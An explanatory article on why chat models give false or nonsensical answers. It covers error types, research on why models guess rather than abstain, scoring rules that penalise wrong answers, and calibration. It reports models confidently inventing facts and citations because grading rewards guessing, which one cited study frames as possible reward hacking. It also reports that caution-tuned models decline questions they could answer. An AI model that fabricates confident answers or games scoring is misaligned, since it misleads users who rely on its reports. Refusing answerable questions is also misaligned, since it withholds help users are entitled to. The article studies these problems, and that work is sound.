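# Incorrect and Nonsensical Outputs from Chat Models, and the Disclaimers and Human Management They Require

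## What counts as an incorrect or nonsensical answer from a chat model?

A chat model is a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in a vast body of writing, with further training for conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are nearly always fluent and often right, but some are false, and occasionally one makes no sense. Because a false answer tends to read just like a true one, the companies that make chat models attach disclaimers (notices that answers may be wrong), and people who depend on the answers have to check them.

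When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the first limitation listed in its launch post was that the model "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, had no source of truth to draw on. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. And the model learned from answers that people had written, although the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the writer knows.

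### How a chat model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses everything written so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Suppose a model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20% after "The capital of Australia is". If the software samples from those probabilities unchanged, it names the wrong city one time in five. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, and "Sydney" comes up about 6% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the ratio shrinks to 2 to 1, and "Sydney" comes up a third of the time. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.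 A low temperature therefore reduces errors only if the most likely token is correct. If training had made "Sydney" more likely than "Canberra", lowering the temperature would make the wrong answer more frequent.

A chat model doesn't look anything up when it generates text, unless the provider has connected a search engine or some other tool. It produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, which is why *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) treats "hallucination" as a judgement that a person makes about the output afterwards.

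The probabilities come from training. In the longest stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns many facts this way because the likely continuation of a sentence is often the true one. It also learns mistakes and fiction, and according to the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), it has no explicit mechanism for distinguishing them from facts.

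Pretraining alone gives a program that continues text. To get one that answers questions, OpenAI had human trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate those conversations. Next it sampled several replies to the same message and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then adjusted the chat model over several rounds so that its replies scored higher. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

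The reward model learns what trainers preferred, so a false statement that a trainer fails to notice can score as well as a true one. OpenAI reported in the same post that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The company also wrote that there was "currently" no source of truth, but some tasks now have one, such as programming, where code either runs or fails. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) contrasts that kind of direct correction with the delayed approval, engagement figures and occasional user edits that a chatbot gets, which are slower and harder to trace to a particular mistake. Much ordinary conversation still provides only this slower feedback.

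The trouble with caution is that a model has no clean border between what it can and cannot answer. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT might claim not to know something under one phrasing and answer correctly after a slight rewording. Push such a model towards "I don't know" and it will abstain on some questions it would have got right. (How scoring and training reward a guess over an abstention is a subject of its own.)

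The mismatch between what the trainer knows and what the model knows is the least obvious of OpenAI's reasons. Leo Gao worked through the argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum. If a trainer knows the population of a small town and writes it down without hedging, a model that never learned the figure learns to state some figure just as flatly. Gao writes this as an identity in probability: P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over h, where x is what the trainer writes and h is a fact that the trainer knows and the model lacks. Sampling from P(x) amounts to drawing a value of h from the model's prior guesses and then writing as though the model had observed that value. In Gao's words, the model will "silently roll the dice". The reverse also happens. When a trainer who doesn't know the figure writes "I'm not sure", a model that does know it learns to withhold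 it.

### The kinds of error

Whether an answer is wrong depends on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is an error in a test of summarization, because it contradicts the passage, but it is correct in a test of general knowledge. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to state which "world" it treats as true and which source takes precedence when two disagree.

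The simplest case is the **false fact**. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. A similar error is the **invented source**. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes the Avianca case, in which a New York attorney used ChatGPT for legal research and a federal judge found made-up citations and quotations in the brief.

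A summary can misrepresent its document even when every figure in it is correct. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news item in which TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but says TechCorp exceeded expectations.

An **outdated fact** was once true but no longer is. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which answers Tokyo rather than Paris when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. The paper does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with everything the model learned. By the same logic, it does count a true answer as a hallucination when a model is given a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars, is asked where the document says they took place, and replies "Paris". The distinction matters less to users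 than to developers, because someone who wanted this year's tax threshold and got last year's still has a wrong answer.

**Faulty reasoning** can produce a wrong answer even when the model has all the facts it needs. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) records ChatGPT denying that 103 is a prime number, claiming that it is divisible by 3 and 101. In another example, a 70-year-old speaker's sister was half the speaker's age when the speaker was six. ChatGPT gave her present age as 73 instead of 67. These examples are historical, and Borji found that an update of 30 January 2023 had already fixed another error, in a puzzle about a trophy and a suitcase.

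**Acceptance of a false premise** occurs when a user's question assumes something untrue and the model builds its answer on it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country the Marx Brothers made up for a film. The model gives a capital, "Freedstadt", and a population of two million, even though a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is fictional. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that models tend to detect when a question leaves out something they need, but usually accept an unsupported premise if they can use it in the answer. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which models agreed more with false claims when users presupposed them more strongly.

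All six of these can be hallucinations in the broad sense, plausible statements that are false or lack support. **Incoherent output** (gibberish, endless repetition, or a plain contradiction) is different because it fails as language or as reasoning. Borji gives a mild example in which ChatGPT wrote that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, then in the next sentence gave their densities as 1.33 and 0.69 grams per cubic centimetre. When the user pointed this out, ChatGPT apologised and withdrew the wrong half of the contradiction. Gibberish is rarer and has its own causes.

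| Kind of error | Usual cause | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Training text lacked the fact, mentioned it rarely or had it wrong | An independent reference |
| Invented source | The model generates a citation in the right form with no record behind it | Opening the source and reading it |
| Unfaithful summary | The model departs from the text it was given | Comparison with the document |
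| Outdated fact | Training text stops at a cutoff date | A current source |
| Faulty reasoning | A wrong step, often from correct facts | Reworking the problem, or running code |
| Accepted false premise | The error is already in the question | Checking the question |
| Incoherent output | Varies from case to case | Careful reading |

A reader can find the fault from the answer alone only for the error in the last row, and sometimes for a wrong step in reasoning. To find any other kind of error, the reader must compare the answer with something else, which differs for each kind. A search tool will correct an outdated Olympic host city, but it won't fix a summary that misreports a document the user supplied. Bang and colleagues similarly point out that teaching a model to abstain prevents inventions but adds no knowledge, while retrieving documents adds knowledge but may still leave a person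 to inspect the result.

### Asking the same question again

Two errors can look identical and still need different treatment. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) followed up on wrong answers by rewording the question and changing the instructions and sampling settings, without giving hints. If the model answered any version correctly, it had the information and failed to use it. They call this a semantic illusion, after people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt, they call the error a confabulation and infer that the information is probably absent or out of reach. If no answer was right but at least one admitted uncertainty, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

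Using these labels, Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The reduction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The detection methods flagged answers that already expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. The labels settled after about ten paraphrases. Only a finding that the model can't answer remains provisional, since another paraphrase may still produce a correct answer.

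Researchers rarely make these distinctions in published results. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. A claim that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40% therefore means little unless readers know which errors were counted.

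Even "confabulation" has no fixed meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change from one random sample to the next. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their detector samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers scatter across the groups. It scored 0.79 at picking out wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it cannot detect a misconception that the model learned from its training text and repeats in all ten answers. Kim and colleagues' scheme would class the sotorasib error as a semantic illusion, because resampling alone recovers the right answer. The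 terms differ even though Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers.

For a user the upshot is fairly simple. Asking again can expose an unstable answer. It cannot vouch for a stable one.

### The quarrel over the word

The usual objection to the term "hallucination", which *Hallucinating with AI* summarises, is that a hallucination is a false perception and chat models perceive nothing. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the medical term for false memories that fill a gap without any intent to deceive, and the US standards agency NIST uses it too. In 2024 researchers at the University of Glasgow proposed "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none, and that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass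 finds north by following a magnetic field. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. Routledge seems right about that, though a model tracks truth only as well as its training text allows, and it gives no sign when it fails. "Hallucination" remains the general term, and users have to check the same things whichever term is used.

### What active management means

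Active management is the continuing human work of testing a chat model, limiting what people use it for, checking its answers, monitoring it in use and correcting what goes wrong. Unlike a disclaimer, it requires that someone be given the time to keep doing it. OpenAI's launch post already contained a little of both. OpenAI admitted that the model made errors, promised regular updates, and ran a filter that it expected to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. It also asked users to report bad answers, with a contest offering up to $500 in credits.

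OpenAI's current help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, advises users to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source", to verify quotations, data and references, and to follow the links it cites. A deployer, meaning an organisation that offers a chat model to its own customers or staff, also has to decide which of the errors in the table are likely in its use of the model and who will look for them. If the tool summarises contracts, for example, someone has to check the summaries against the contracts.

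## Why does a chat model guess when it does not know?

A chat model can write "I don't know" as easily as any other text, but when it lacks a fact it often guesses instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

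Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). They claim that pretraining produces a model that states some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true, and they support this with a proof. They also claim that guessing survives the later stages of training because developers grade models in a way that gives a guess a better score than an admission of ignorance. They support this second claim with an argument about incentives and some small experiments.

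### From judging statements to producing them

The proof links producing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true. Roughly, a pretrained model that would be bad at judging must also produce errors.

Take a finite collection of plausible texts, split into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and assume that every training text is valid. The model gives each text x a probability, p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, which is how often a text sampled from the model is an error.

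Now turn the model into a judge and set it an exam. Half the items come from the same distribution as the training data, so they are true. The other half are random picks from E. The judge accepts an item as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the collection, and rejects it otherwise. Its share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

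err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The symbol δ measures a mismatch between the model and its training data. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training data.

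The factor of 2 comes from the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts a false text, that text comes up in the exam with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. If the judge rejects true texts that make up a share b of the training data, those texts are b/2 of the exam, but the model must give texts below the line a total probability within δ of b. Very little of that can go to true texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

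The formula can be checked on the birthday of a person whose birthday never appears in the training text, ignoring abstention for now. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. That is correct for every false date but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the exam, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. Counting directly gives 364/365, or 99.726%.

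The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts above the line, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the loss, and if it gave too little, scaling them up would. The slope of the loss under this scaling has magnitude δ. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training it to a minimum of the loss therefore leaves δ near zero, which is a weak form of calibration.

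Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting the distribution of language, however the program does it. A popular explanation instead blames hallucination on "autocomplete" starting a sentence that it can't finish truthfully, so they stress that the proof doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time.

### Facts that appear once

The general bound doesn't give the size of err_iiv for any real subject. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues get a figure by counting singletons, which are questions answered exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, we should expect a pretrained model to answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly.

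The argument uses facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how much that text has missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It does not claim that the model forgets whatever it saw only once. If the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 800 of them about celebrities who come up repeatedly and 200 about people who come up once each, then roughly one in five further mentions from the same sources would concern somebody who has not come up at all. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so nearly every date it could name is wrong.

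A model could get every singleton right and still make these errors. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every date in its training data, including those it saw only once, and picks at random only for people it has never seen. If it abstains as often as the training data does, its error rate is just below the singleton rate, apart from a small allowance for chance. A real network that forgot some of the dates it saw once would do worse.

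The full statement is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. For a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, leaving 19% before any mismatch. For a million examples the term in N alone takes off almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. So the 20% is a limit for very large collections. It also applies to questions that come up as often as they do in the training text. Someone who asks only about obscure relatives will see far more errors than that.

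The evidence supports this part of the theory reasonably well. Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also say that a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

The singleton rate explains invented references to books and articles less well. A publication usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page, a CV and other people's bibliographies, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet invented references, like those in the Avianca brief, are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is only a lower bound, so a model can make more errors than it requires, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is a fair reply,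 but it means the singleton rate doesn't account for invented references.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" applies the same theorem to the unreliable network, treating it as a "poor model", one that can't represent the pattern even when the data contain it. One example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Some other errors come from questions that no feasible computation can answer, such as what an encrypted message says. A model that learns from false text will also repeat some of it, but the proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes clean data.

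### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers do a good deal after pretraining to reduce hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues accept that much of it works. Their second claim is that errors persist because most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) reward guessing. As in an exam without negative marking, a correct answer gets 1 point and anything else gets 0. A model with a chance c of being right averages c points by answering and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever c is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365, as when guessing someone's birthday.

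To check how common such grading was, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6 and a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could easily get the lower score.

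OpenAI's blog post on the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The percentages are shares of the whole set.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, answered two percentage points more of the questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave wrong answers to three questions in four. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24%.

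The comparison is good evidence that accuracy scores leave out something users care about, but weaker evidence that accuracy-based grading caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in much more than how often they abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and finished models throughout development, so they tend to keep whatever raises the score. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't trace it through the training of any particular model.

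### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy they propose is to charge for errors. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, the confidence below which you would rather have no answer. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1−t). For a model with a chance c of being right, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score if this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c − ct > t − ct, which simplifies to c > t. The penalty therefore makes a model break even when c equals the chosen threshold, t.

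With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess would have been worth +0.6. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would move the break-even point to two-thirds. The *Nature* version has it right.)

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for an answer with 60% confidence | Better choice |
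|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A grader can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer has a more than 75% chance of being right.

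Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the SimpleQA ranking. Compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, o4-mini gives 2 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per error favours gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of a full point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. A program that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat both. This is an awkward feature of the rule on hard questions and a good reason to look at results under several penalties.

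Negative marking is an old practice that American and Indian entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding the penalty to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many others reward guessing. They also suggest including the penalty in each question, as in an exam paper. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. Stating the penalty lets a single model adapt to each one. Otherwise, a cautious model would score best under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers could keep arguing about which penalty is fair.

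In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric and test it on two models from the same families. In their own run without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. When they added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

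One line of instructions nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers. The model had been abstaining on about 62% of the questions it could have guessed at. When it guessed instead, its correct answers rose by only about six percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right. It seems the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

In a larger experiment in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer would have reason to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. In tests on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models. It also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. When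 each error lost one point and the rubric stated this penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 per question for GPT-5.

These results support penalising errors more strongly than they support telling the model about the penalty. Even a hidden penalty of one point favoured the safeguard for all four models. With an open rubric and no penalty, the safeguard didn't reduce accuracy, but it worked by picking the better of two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Yet at the strictest settings, where the question said that an error would lose 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Knowing the penalty does not help much if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

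### Training on facts the model never learned

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can by itself encourage a model to make things up. Leo Gao argued that this can happen when the trainers know more than the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now well out of date.

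To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it questions built from Wikidata, a public database, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They used ten prompts for each question and collected 170 answers. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, trained the model on each, and tested it on other questions.

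The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training it had picked up few of them, and they did little harm. Once it did learn them, its answers to other questions got worse, along a nearly straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that were known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that were unknown and learned)

Accuracy is in percent, and the formula accounts for 86% of the variation. By this formula, learning a new fact lowered accuracy about as much as practising a familiar one raised it. After 50 passes through a set made up entirely of unknown facts, the model scored 25.8% on the full test, compared with 37.5% at the best stopping point. The new facts disturbed the model's existing knowledge more than they filled gaps in it. On questions whose answers it had reliably known before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping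 point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Two precautions avoided most of the damage: stopping training after five to ten passes, when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, and removing the unknown facts from the fine-tuning set, which did not reduce accuracy. But Gekhman and colleagues used test accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination and did not measure abstention, so their figures can't show whether a model would have abstained if given the option.

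*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings about the mechanism. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses its fine-tuning data gave for unknown facts, even if those were confident names and dates. This suggests that fine-tuning a model to answer such questions with "I don't know" should lead it to imitate that instead. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so a model can give a new fact in reply to the wrong question.

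### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although several writers have concluded that it is and people sometimes cite their work in support. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Their theorem allows for this through δ, which measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data. If the training text mostly gives dates in reply to questions about birthdays, a model that always abstains differs greatly from that text, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound requires no errors. They prove that a model can't both match the distribution of its training text closely and avoid errors on facts it has no way to learn.

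Pretraining pushes towards that match, but later training may not preserve it. The proof therefore covers only the raw pretrained model. It sets no minimum error rate for the finished chat model, so the explanation for that model's guessing has to come from fine-tuning and grading.

A model that always abstains is useless. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. OpenAI argues that recognising one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to determine its confidence. Declining is easy when the model has no relevant knowledge,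 but most of the difficulty comes from partial knowledge, where the model has to tell a weak memory from a guess.

Connecting a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Search supplies many missing facts, but if it finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. Some questions have no available answer, so accuracy can't reach 100% on a representative sample of what people ask.

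Most of the proof's assumptions are conservative. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and that each fact has a single wording, and relaxing either assumption would probably raise the error rate. They also assume that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples, which they call unrealistic. The proof classifies answers crudely. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout, and a hedged reply such as "probably in the autumn" does not fit naturally as correct, wrong or abstaining.

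The argument about incentives is more open to challenge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of a wrong answer, that the model can't retrieve the fact and that guessing is rewarded, but don't separate them by experiment. The study is meant to complement their work, not correct it. It compares questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. The model's ability to retrieve an answer is nearly the same in both cases, but an honest reply looks different, so a change in behaviour between them is harder to attribute to missing knowledge alone.

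Human rankings are a rival source of the incentive to guess. ChatGPT's trainers preferred longer answers, so a reward model built on their rankings would score a full answer above an abstention even if no public benchmark existed. Developers also do not have to use a public benchmark's scoring in training. A company that wants more abstentions can penalise errors in its own reward. Kalai and colleagues are probably right that leaderboards discourage this, because the resulting model would look worse. Reforming the leaderboards would remove that reason to prefer guessing, but it would not make any developer train against guessing.

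### Scoring and training since the proposal

The proposal recommends rescoring existing tests. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) took a first step by adapting 12 benchmarks to a different rule that also scores a confident error lower than an abstention. On half the benchmarks, all six models tested scored below zero.

At least one prominent leaderboard has since partly adopted a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, cites Kalai and colleagues and scores a wrong answer lower than an abstention. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The test is now one of nine that make up the firm's overall ranking of models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*,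 but the ranking uses separate scores for accuracy and avoiding hallucinations instead of the net score. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the weights in version 5.0 as 10% for accuracy, which still rewards a lucky guess, and 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

Anthropic reports a net score for its Claude models, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. On factual questions without search, Anthropic found that a recent model, Mythos 5.1, abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1 therefore did better than Mythos 5 on accuracy but slightly worse on net score.

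Researchers have also moved the penalty from the test into training. A difficulty is that a model trained at a single threshold learns how cautious to be at that threshold and no other. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets round this by having the model state a confidence p with each answer and averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average works out, up to scaling, as

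reward = v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take the model that is 60% sure. If it states 60%, it expects 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.36. If it claims certainty, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. No other figure does better than the true one, so the model gains by reporting its confidence accurately, and a user or a program can then discard any answer below a chosen level.

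*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) follows the original proposal more closely. The user writes a target into the prompt, say 90%, and the model chooses which questions to answer so that at least that share of its answers is right. Earlier attempts to train one model for many targets failed because the model did not learn to tell the targets apart. This study reports the first success. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a deployer who wanted this behaviour would have to decide how serious a wrong answer is and put the target in the model's standing instructions.

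## Why does a wrong answer sound as sure as a right one?

A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20% will sometimes write "The capital of Australia is Sydney." That sentence has the same grammar and tone as the correct one, and it doesn't show that the model gave "Sydney" a probability of only 20%.

When people say that a model "was confident", they usually mean the confidence its answer expresses through phrases such as "definitely" or "I'm about 90% sure". They could also mean the probability the model gave to its words, or a signal in its internal state of having learned the fact. A model generates phrases like "90% sure" in the same way as the rest of its answer, so they need not match either the probabilities or the internal signals.

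The probability of a reply depends on its wording as well as its facts. Suppose a model always gives Paris as the capital of France, but writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital of France is Paris" 20%. No single reply has a probability above 50%, even though they all give the same answer. To find the model's confidence in that answer, researchers have to add up the probabilities of all the replies that mean the same thing.

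### Calibration, and how later training damages it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The table compares two imaginary models that each give 100 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Right answers per 100, calibrated model | Right answers per 100, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 45 |
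| 80% | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 95 | 70 |

Both models average about 78% confidence, but the calibrated model gets 78% of its answers right and the overconfident one only 58%. Someone who accepted only answers given with 95% confidence would get 5 wrong answers per hundred from the calibrated model and 30 from the overconfident one.

A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong, and its confidence scores may not help anyone find the errors. A model that is right 58% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 58% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

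Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this was true of GPT-4 until later training made its calibration much worse. Free-form answers are harder to assess because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies to each question and used a second model to reduce each one to a short answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, so if 70% of the replies amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

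They tested models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on four sets of questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

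Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation similar to Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's replies agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of that answer would reduce the training loss, so pretraining should already have made the change if it is easy to learn. But to make this change, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, which answer it will give. That is feasible when the question asks for a capital city. When the model reasons step by step, the answer depends on working it hasn't done yet, which would explain why reasoning disrupts calibration.

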